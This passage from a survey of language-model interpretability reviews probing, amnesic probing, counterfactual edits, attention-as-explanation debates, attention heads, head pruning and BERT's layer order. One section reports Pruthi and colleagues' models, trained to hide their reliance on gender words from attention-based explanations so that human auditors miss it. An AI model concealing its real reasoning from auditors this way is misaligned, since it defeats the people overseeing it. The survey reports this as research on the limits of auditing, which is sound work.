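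Their illustration uses two-number hidden states, where the first number encodes a person's profession and the second gender. Suppose a model reads profession from the sign of the first number and ignores the second. A probe that used only the gender information would have weights (0, 1), but because profession and gender correlate in the training data, the actual probe might learn (1, 2). Projecting out that direction moves a man at (1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.2) and a woman with the same profession at (1, −3) to (2, −1). The man's first number changes sign, so the model gets his profession wrong. The model's accuracy drops even though it never used gender, and its answers now depend on gender.

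Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They trained a version of RoBERTa to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples that could not teach it to rely on negation words such as "never". Removing information about negation should not have affected it, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. They concluded that amnesic probing would lead researchers to believe wrongly in such cases that the model uses the property.

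The drops in accuracy in amnesic probing are hard to interpret. A word's part of speech correlates strongly with its identity, so removing part of speech probably also removes some of the information BERT needs to predict the word. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, since random directions mostly miss whatever correlates with part of speech. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above its original level, because knowing the right label makes the word easier to guess. They acknowledge that such a recovery could also make up for the loss of unrelated information.

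The result for phrase boundaries is more robust, because collateral damage cannot explain why accuracy barely changed. But it applies only to linear information in the last layer. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them from some middle layers reduced accuracy more.

Even a perfectly clean removal would say less about BERT than it seems to. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, proved that, under certain conditions, removing all information about a property increases a model's prediction error by an amount that grows with

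ρ = H(T) / H(W)

Here H(T) is the information in the labels and H(W) is the information in the text. Researchers can estimate both from labelled text without examining the model under study. So if removing part of speech does more harm than removing phrase boundaries, the difference may partly reflect how much information each carries about English text, and could appear in any good word predictor.

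Better removal methods have since appeared. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection removes roughly as much linear information about gender as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbs the rest of the space less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with this method and with LEACE, which is also precise. With nullspace projection, removing the property did less harm than removing random directions in two of three cases, which by Elazar and colleagues' standard is no evidence that the model uses the property. This did not happen with either newer method. Amnesic probing is therefore still a reasonable approach, but its original figures for individual properties deserve little weight.

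Models use some of the information that probes find in them, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show which parts. The claim that models use all of it did not hold up.

### Turning singular into plural

Almost any damage to a model makes it less accurate, which is the basic weakness of erasure. A stricter test changes a property to its opposite and checks whether the model makes the specific mistake that should follow. This takes only a small change to the projection formula:

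r′ = r − α θ(θ · r) / ‖θ‖²

With α = 1, this erases the property as before. With α = 2, it reflects the hidden state to the other side of the line. In the two-number example, "keys" moves from (3, 1) to (−1, −3), exactly where "key" was. If a model uses this signal, it should now choose "is" after "keys". General damage would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, so a score far below that is good evidence that the edit changed the grammatical number the model works with. (Researchers have made similar edits to Othello-GPT, a model trained on board-game moves.)

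In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used this kind of edit on sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". To choose "is", BERT has to treat the verb as outside the relative clause "that the officers love". They found eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside, and moved the hidden state at the blanked-out verb to the "inside" side. This raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points.

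Pushing the other way reduced it by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, it fell by up to 16 points. As expected, the edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly.

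Probes could detect the clauses at every layer of BERT, but only edits to layers 5 to 8 had the expected effect. Here too, a high probe score gave little indication of where the model uses the information.

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) changed how BERT's hidden states encode subject number. They used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then moved hidden states toward the opposite number with a strength of α = 5. Editing every token at layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject at that layer reduced it to 57.5%.

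The difference comes from sentences that show the subject's number more than once. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect on such sentences, and neither did editing both the subject and "admires", which suggests that BERT had already spread the information to other tokens. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number, and editing it alone at any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero.

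In the top layers, editing the directions learned from subjects no longer had much effect. But when Hao and Linzen learned new directions from the verb's position, the edit at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Information about number therefore moves from the subject to the verb, which fits the finding by Lasri and colleagues that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

Kumar's objection has less force here. If the eight directions carried a lot of unrelated information, the edit should have disrupted other predictions too. Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs and found no increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. The same edit along eight random directions made perplexity about 53 times higher. Hao and Linzen got similar results on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random seeds.

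However, the test sentences all followed one template, and BERT may draw on other cues in natural text. An α of 5 also moves hidden states well past their mirror images. Smaller values had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

The claim that an internal signal for grammatical number drives verb agreement has held up. Erasure experiments by Lasri and colleagues support it for BERT. Yao and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion for Pythia-1b, which predicts text from left to right.

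### Probe scores and grammatical performance

Probe scores could still be a rough guide to behaviour, in which case models whose hidden states yield better parse trees would tend to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models, from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to Llama 3. Christopher Manning, who co-invented the structural probe, was a co-author.

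They trained that probe and two related ones on each model. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, nearly identical, is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Finally, they fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.13 and not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the line explained about 5% of the variation between models. For a probe that predicts which word each word attaches to, the slope was zero. On subject-verb agreement, where sentence structure should matter a lot, models with better probe scores were slightly less accurate, though this too was not statistically significant.

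Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant relationship. It was anaphor agreement, which covers words like "himself" and "themselves". Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word vectors, a task designed to exclude syntax. But this control probe predicted how well models handled irregular word forms, so one such correlation is weak evidence.

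They also checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, in individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would agree.

This comparison of scores involved no edits to hidden states, so it doesn't rule out that the models use syntactic structure. Most of them also do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe to explain. Nikoulina and colleagues found a clearer relationship when they deleted growing shares of RoBERTa's weights. Its probe scores mostly declined along with its ability to predict words. Probe scores may therefore help identify a badly damaged model, but they are a poor way to rank good models on grammar.

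Recent work has tried probes closer to the behaviour in question. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical generally do worse on BLiMP than comparing the model's probabilities. On some of the benchmark's sets, however, the probes did better for nearly every model, so hidden states can contain grammatical distinctions that the probabilities don't reflect. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports higher probe scores for agreement than for ellipsis or quantifiers such as "every".

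Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual procedure and predicted hidden states from linguistic properties. They left out one group of properties at a time to measure what syntax adds beyond word identity, and found that each group made its own contribution. This deals with some of the correlations that mislead ordinary probes, but they note that it still can't establish what information a model uses.

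Interventions remain a more direct test than probing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening the output of three attention heads in Pythia 1B generally improved the model's accuracy on BLiMP sentences with displaced words, as in "What did the author write?", or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. For one sentence pattern, accuracy instead improved when the heads were slightly weakened.

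## Altering attention weights and removing attention heads

Attention weights look easier to interpret than hidden states. The model already computes them, so reading them doesn't require training a probe, and the weights for each word add up to 1. By 2019, researchers commonly shaded the most heavily weighted words in a text and presented the shading as the reason for a prediction. They also used the weights to match particular heads in BERT with particular grammatical relations. They noticed that many heads put most of their weight on separators, and that removing heads often did little harm. Each of these observations led to a claim that others could test.

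### Weights as explanations

The claim that attention explains predictions mostly concerned text classifiers built on LSTMs, with a single layer of attention at the end. Such a classifier turns a text into one hidden state h per word, gives each a weight α, and predicts from the weighted average:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

Even if "waste" has the largest attention weight in a negative film review, it may not be why the model called the review negative.

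Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, including the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the weights stay fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average τ for some of their datasets, with a range where the two classes differed. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, while the simpler model processes each word separately before attention.

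| Dataset | BiLSTM | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in output gave similarly weak correlations with attention for the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth about importance, but the two generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

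They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights 100 times per text often changed the prediction little, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. In one negative review, where the output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the median change was 0.006. Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum. In the negative review, they shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with essentially no effect on the output.

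Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was responsible, because it mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state. Suppose three words have θ · h values of −4.0, −4.1 and −3.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted average of −4.0 and an output of 0.018. Moving the 0.8 to the last word gives −3.93 and 0.019. The weights hardly matter because all three hidden states give nearly the same prediction.

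The diabetes task was the exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the output, probably because a few words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in more than four out of five documents neither removal changed the predicted class. They also removed weights one after another until the class changed, and compared removing the largest first with removing them in order of their gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the size order did. In models without such mixing, the size order worked about as well as the gradient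 order, or better. This supports the suspicion about the BiLSTM.

### Detached weights and trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but thought that the altered weights proved little. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them. Training adjusts that part together with the rest of the network, and there was no evidence that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Searching separately for each text also made such weights easy to find. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number.

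Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that if a second set of weights gives the same prediction, the first may still be a correct explanation, just not the only one. They added that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much weights normally vary. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds, the weights on SST were surprisingly stable. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the adversarial differences looked less impressive.

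Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On two news datasets, fixing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because weights that a model can do without provide little evidence about whether attention explains its predictions.

For a fairer test, they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. The training objective was

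loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. The same model now had to work for every text. As a further check, they took the weights from each model, fixed them in a simple network that sees every word in isolation, and trained that network on the task. If the weights pick out informative words, the simple network should do well. With λ = 0.001, the results were:

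| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Divergence of adversary's weights | F1, simple network with original weights | F1, simple network with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
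| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The IMDb adversary classifies reviews as well as the original does, with weights nearly as different as they can be. So the strong form of the claim still fails despite the objection about detached weights, because trained models with very different weights do exist. But the original's weights are a good guide to which words are informative and the adversary's are a poor one, so ordinary training had produced weights that carry real information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible account of a prediction, but that nobody should treat it as the only true one.

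The adversary on IMDb can only match the original if the information from telling words reaches its output some other way. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how this can happen. They picked words that a model was supposed to ignore and added a penalty to its training:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the share of attention on those words. In one task, models used short biographies to classify people as physicians or surgeons, in data skewed so that gender helped predict the answer. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words like "she" and "Mr." and was 96.4% accurate. With the penalty, that share fell below 0.01% and accuracy was 96.7%. A BiLSTM that never saw the gender words was only 93.3% accurate, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

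BERT could also rely on words while giving them almost no attention at the position used for the prediction. On a task where only pronouns reliably indicated the answer, the average share of that position's attention on pronouns fell from 80.8% to under 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Without pronouns, accuracy was 72.8%.

Pruthi and colleagues then set the BiLSTM's attention to pronouns to exactly zero. The model still got over 99% of cases right, since the LSTM had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A model with no LSTM dropped to about 50%, because it couldn't copy the information and had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns to offset their tiny attention weights.

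Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes in 66% of cases when the highlights came from ordinary attention weights, and in none when they came from manipulated weights. The study rules out attention weights as a means of auditing a developer who wants to hide how a model makes its predictions. It doesn't show that the attention weights of ordinary models mislead people, because Pruthi and colleagues had trained these models to deceive.

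To repair the link between weights and words, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, later proposed training methods that keep each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. They reported that these methods make attention a more trustworthy guide. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested the more modest claim that the largest weights go to the hidden states that carry the most information about the output. This was generally true for BiLSTMs with one common type of attention, although the order became unreliable when weights were close together.

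Later work narrowed the claim that attention weights explain predictions. The weights are a rough guide to which hidden states matter, and to which words matter if the model has mixed little information between words beforehand. Transformers like BERT mix this information at every layer, so there is less reason to trust that the words with high attention weights are the ones that matter.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

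Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used attention to study what BERT had learned about grammar, whether or not that knowledge affected a given prediction. For each of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT, they treated the other word with the largest weight as the head's predicted grammatical link. This method requires no training, so any grammatical knowledge it finds cannot have been learned by a probe.

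Position is the obvious confounder. In English, "the" usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word will look as though it follows grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset, such as "two words to the left". On news text from the Penn Treebank, the accuracies, in percent, included:

| Relation | Example | Best head (layer-number) | Accuracy | Fixed offset |
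|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | "opened the **door**" | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | "to the **cabinet**" | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Determiner | "**the** old keys" | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary | "**was** opened" | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject | "the **keys** rust" | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective | "**old** keys" | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun before a noun | "**cabinet** door" | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
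| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads track a grammatical relation far more closely than word position can explain. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head does no better than always picking the word at a fixed distance, and no single head tracks grammar well as a whole. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

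*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) gives a more sceptical account of such heads. It searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, but mostly found heads that attend to the previous or next word, which made it hard to separate grammar from position. This result fits the lower rows of the table better than the upper ones.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the analysis on a different collection of parsed sentences, using RoBERTa and the larger BERT, which has 384 heads. They added a baseline from a BERT with random weights. For direct objects, the best head in BERT scored 86.4%, a fixed offset 40.5% and the best head in the random network 12.9%. For subjects, the figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8%. The random network had just as many heads, so choosing the best of many does not explain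 Clark's result. RoBERTa's best head for direct objects scored 69.3%, still well above the offset.

Htut and colleagues also tried to build whole parse trees from the attention weights of single heads. The trees were only a little better than ones that link each word to the next, even though the method was given each sentence's true root. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues had found for grammar as a whole. Their probe, trained on the attention weights of all heads together with ordinary word vectors, attached 77% of words correctly, against 30% when most of BERT's parameters were random. So the grammatical information in the attention weights is spread over many heads.

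The finding extends to models trained for translation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reports a head in an English–Russian model that attended from verbs to their objects 78% of the time. Always choosing the word at the most common offset from the verb would find the object 41% of the time. For adjectives and their nouns, heads again did only slightly better than this baseline.

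The claim that particular heads follow particular grammatical relations held up for the relations where heads clearly beat a baseline based on word position. It describes where certain attention patterns occur but does not establish that BERT uses those heads to make its predictions. Clark and colleagues said they would consider such a head an important finding even if the model did not always use it. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer evidence that a head's effect can depend on context and on other heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), the standard survey of research on BERT, also warns that published pictures of attention are often cherry-picked, which is a good reason to rely on accuracies and baselines instead.

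### Separators as a way to do nothing

In BERT's head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs. Clark and colleagues noticed that words other than nouns mostly attended in this head to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places at the end of each passage. Across layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to separators. A token that appears twice in a 128-token text would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

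Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", which a head falls back on when its usual function doesn't apply. In support, they measured how strongly BERT's prediction error responds to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to separators becomes high, the error hardly responds to the weights on separators. Another possible explanation was that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. Heads should then attend broadly over the passage when they process a separator, but over 90% of the attention from separators went to separators.

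Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a head can give a token most of its weight and take almost nothing from it. A head's output for one word is

y = Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the vector that the head computes from token x before applying the weight. What a token contributes therefore depends on the length of αf(x), which can be small even if α is large. Here is an example with two-number vectors:

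| Token | Weight α | Vector f(x) | Contribution αf(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.9 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.027, 0.036) | 0.045 |
| keys | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

"Keys" has a ninth of the separator's weight but contributes eleven times as much. Shading by attention weight would give the opposite impression. (The manipulated model that lengthened its pronoun vectors used the same arithmetic in reverse.)

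Real vectors vary less than this. In the smaller BERT, their lengths typically differ from a head's average by about 22%. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69), so their contributions were generally small. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.25). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so this problem affects the evidence for grammatical heads much less.

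This also accounts for the earlier result on prediction error. With L for the error, its response to a single weight is

∂L/∂α = (∂L/∂y) · f(x)

which tends to be small when f(x) is short. The derivative treats each weight as free to change by itself, however. In the model they must add up to 1, so whatever the separator takes comes out of the other tokens' shares. Without the separator in the example, "keys" would get a weight of 1 and the head's output would be about nine times as long. Weight on the separator turns the head down.

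Researchers later saw a similar pattern in models that predict text from left to right, where the surplus weight usually falls on the first token, and began to call such tokens attention sinks. The reason for them lies in softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores s into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If a head gives three tokens a score of −5 each, meaning that none is relevant, softmax still gives each a third of the weight. A variant called softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so the same three tokens get only 2% in total. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) compares the two functions in a simplified mathematical model with one relevant token per sequence. With ordinary softmax, heads that are not following the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones, while softmax-1 lets them reduce their attention.

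The claim that separators work as a "do nothing" option held up. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that heads in BERT draw little from separators despite giving them large attention weights. The properties of softmax explain why an idle head must still put its attention weight somewhere, though the support for this explanation comes from a simplified model that has no separators and was not trained on language.

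### Removing heads

If many heads are idle much of the time, a model might work without them. Two groups tested this in May 2019, and their results are easy to confuse because they removed heads in different ways.

Voita and colleagues worked on translation models with two halves, an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They gave each of the encoder's 48 heads a switch and continued training with

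loss = translation error + λ × expected number of heads switched on

Raising λ removes more heads. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a translation quality score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. But the encoder's other weights kept training throughout, so the remaining parts could adapt. Only the decoder stayed fixed, to keep it from compensating for the removed heads.

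The heads that remained longest were mostly those with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation. When 17 heads were left, the encoder still had heads for every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. This is some evidence that grammatical heads are useful for translation, which attention patterns alone could not show.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In a large translation model, they switched off the encoder's 96 heads one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and 4 of those improved it. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any single layer to its best head without a statistically significant drop in performance. A clear exception was the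 translation model's last layer of decoder attention to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points, from about 36.

These experiments leave the rest of the model intact. If two heads do the same job, removing either one costs nothing, but removing both may cost a lot. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively across all layers, starting with those whose switch ξ (1 for on, 0 for off) had the least effect on the model's error L:

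importance = average of |∂L/∂ξ|

They could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell noticeably. Beyond that it dropped sharply.

Part of this limit came from the ranking. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) reports a method that learns which heads to keep. With only 24 heads left, BERT was over 70% accurate on the same sentence task when this method selected the heads, and less than 50% accurate when they were selected by Michel's ranking. On a translation task, also with 24 heads left, the learned selection scored above 20 BLEU and Michel's ranking scored close to zero. The order of removal clearly matters, although 70% accuracy is still a substantial drop for BERT.

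*Specialization of softmax attention heads* suggests that the number of heads one can safely remove depends on how many distinct features the heads have to detect. In its simplified model, about one head per feature has to stay, and the rest can be removed safely. Language has many more features than models like BERT have heads, and nobody has a list of them, so we can't use this rule to predict how many heads BERT needs.

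The claim that most attention heads can be removed with little loss of performance survived only in a narrower form. It holds for most heads when only one is removed, and for the encoders in Voita's translation models if training continues during the removal. Michel and colleagues reported that it does not hold when most heads are removed at once from an already trained model.

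## Reanalysis and reruns on other data, random seeds and newer models

Researchers also claimed that particular layers and neurons in BERT, not just attention heads, handle particular kinds of information. One claim was that BERT's layers follow the same order of steps as older language-processing software, with grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Another was that a single neuron represents a concept, which people can identify by reading the texts that activate it most. Both claims came from studying one model on a limited set of texts. Later researchers tested them by recalculating published numbers, changing the texts, repeating the analysis with other random seeds and studying newer models.

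### How BERT's layers got an order

Before neural networks became dominant, language software often tagged each word's part of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally linked expressions that refer to the same person or thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) concluded in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT carries out these steps in identifiable regions. They probed the larger, 24-layer BERT on eight tasks and summarised the results for each task with two numbers.

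For the centre of gravity, they gave the probe a mixture of a word's hidden states from all layers:

input = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ add up to 1, and γ is an overall scale. The probe learns the weights during its training, so a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

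centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes. Each could use one more layer than the one before, and they recorded how much the extra layer improved the score:

Δ_ℓ = score with layers up to ℓ − score with layers up to ℓ − 1

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

The centre of gravity describes which layers a probe draws on when it can use all of them. The expected layer describes how far up the model the probe has to go before it can do the task. Tenney and colleagues saw a "natural progression" in the results, from parts of speech to phrases, then links between words, semantic roles and finally coreference.

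In the same year, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah probed the smaller BERT layer by layer and described a similar arrangement, with surface properties such as sentence length in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. These two studies became the usual references for the idea that BERT contains a pipeline.

### Late or just spread out

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, noticed that both studies had reached their conclusions by looking at charts and tables, so they calculated the correlations. Across Tenney's eight tasks, the expected layer correlates very strongly with a task's place in the classical pipeline (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

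The two measures ask different questions, so they don't have to agree. A property may first become available in a low layer and still be easy to read much higher up, where a probe might prefer to get it. But this leaves only the expected layer as support for the order, and the expected layer has a flaw. Here are three invented tasks in a model with four layers:

| Task | Gain from layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
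|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3.7 |

Task C does depend on the top of the model. Task B has a higher expected layer than task A only because its gains are spread evenly across the layers, which always puts the expected layer in the middle. Its expected layer of 2.5 doesn't mean that the model performs task B at that layer.

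In Tenney's results, the largest gain always comes from one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes from the first. The supposedly later tasks differ in that smaller gains continue into higher layers. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from a perfectly even spread, and this correlated with pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). The three most semantic tasks had no clear location. Spread also correlates strongly with difficulty (|r| = 0.879), so the progression may partly reflect that harder tasks keep benefiting from extra layers.

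They also consider it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because these are only ranks. This objection seems weaker to me than the one about spread, so their results without averages are worth examining.

An analysis using only the rank of each layer's gain still showed the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though less clearly than the difference in spread.

In Tenney's results, a probe's score often falls substantially when it is given access to another layer, even though it has at least as much information as before. Tenney and colleagues suggested that an added layer can bring distracting features that lead the probe to overfit. If so, the gain in score from adding a layer reflects both what the layer contributes and how well the probe handles more input, and these effects are hard to separate.

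Jawahar's results are simpler to check, because each task has one best layer out of 12:

| Group | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Two neighbouring words swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Subject singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Object singular or plural | 7 |
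| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Two clauses swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | One word replaced by an odd one | 12 |

The surface tasks score best at different layers from the other tasks, but the syntactic and semantic tasks mostly share the same best layers. Kendall's τ between a task's best layer and its group (surface, syntactic or semantic) is 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. For some tasks, the best layer also means little because another layer scores almost as well. For tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 points.

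The labels are also debatable. A reviewer objected that tense and number arguably concern grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group would leave only two semantic tasks, at layers 9 and 12. That pattern looks more like the original claim, but two tasks are very little evidence.

### Changing the test sentences

The order of the tasks also depends on which sentences researchers use. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the expected-layer analysis on the smaller BERT with seven tasks. They confirmed Tenney's experimental findings but disagreed about what caused them.

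They suspected that context length, the distance between the first and last words involved in a prediction, affected the results. A model can recognise "New York" as a place by combining two neighbouring words, but a verb and the subject it has to be linked to may be separated by a long clause. For several tasks, including coreference and links between words, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

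This can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose the expected layers are as follows (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that Slobodkin and colleagues found):

| Task | Context of 3–5 words | Context of 9 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| Links between words | 3 | 5 |
| Names | 4 | 6 |

BERT needs fewer layers for links than for names, whether both are short or both are long. But if every link in the test data is long and every name is short, links score 5 and names score 4, so parsing seems to come later than recognizing names.

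In one case, giving two tasks the same mix of test example lengths changed the difference between their expected layers by 1.24. Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix for each task separately. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the order isn't arbitrary, and some of the mixes they used are extreme. But because the order depends on the lengths of the test examples, it can't be a fixed sequence of processing steps in BERT.

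### Twenty seeds for the probe

Niu and colleagues also built their own probe, GridLoc. It computes new weights for each sentence, over both layers and tokens, whereas Tenney's probe learned one set of layer weights for all sentences. They trained it on Jawahar's ten tasks with 20 random seeds, and recorded the results after each of 30 rounds of training, which gave 600 results per task.

The outcome matched their reanalysis. Kendall's τ between a task's top layer and its group was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The 600 results are not fully independent, because each run produced 30 of them, but the syntactic and semantic tasks remain as hard to separate as before.

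The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run often favoured layer 12. In one run tracked over time, the average weights didn't settle until about the fifteenth round. A chart of layer weights from a single run can therefore be misleading.

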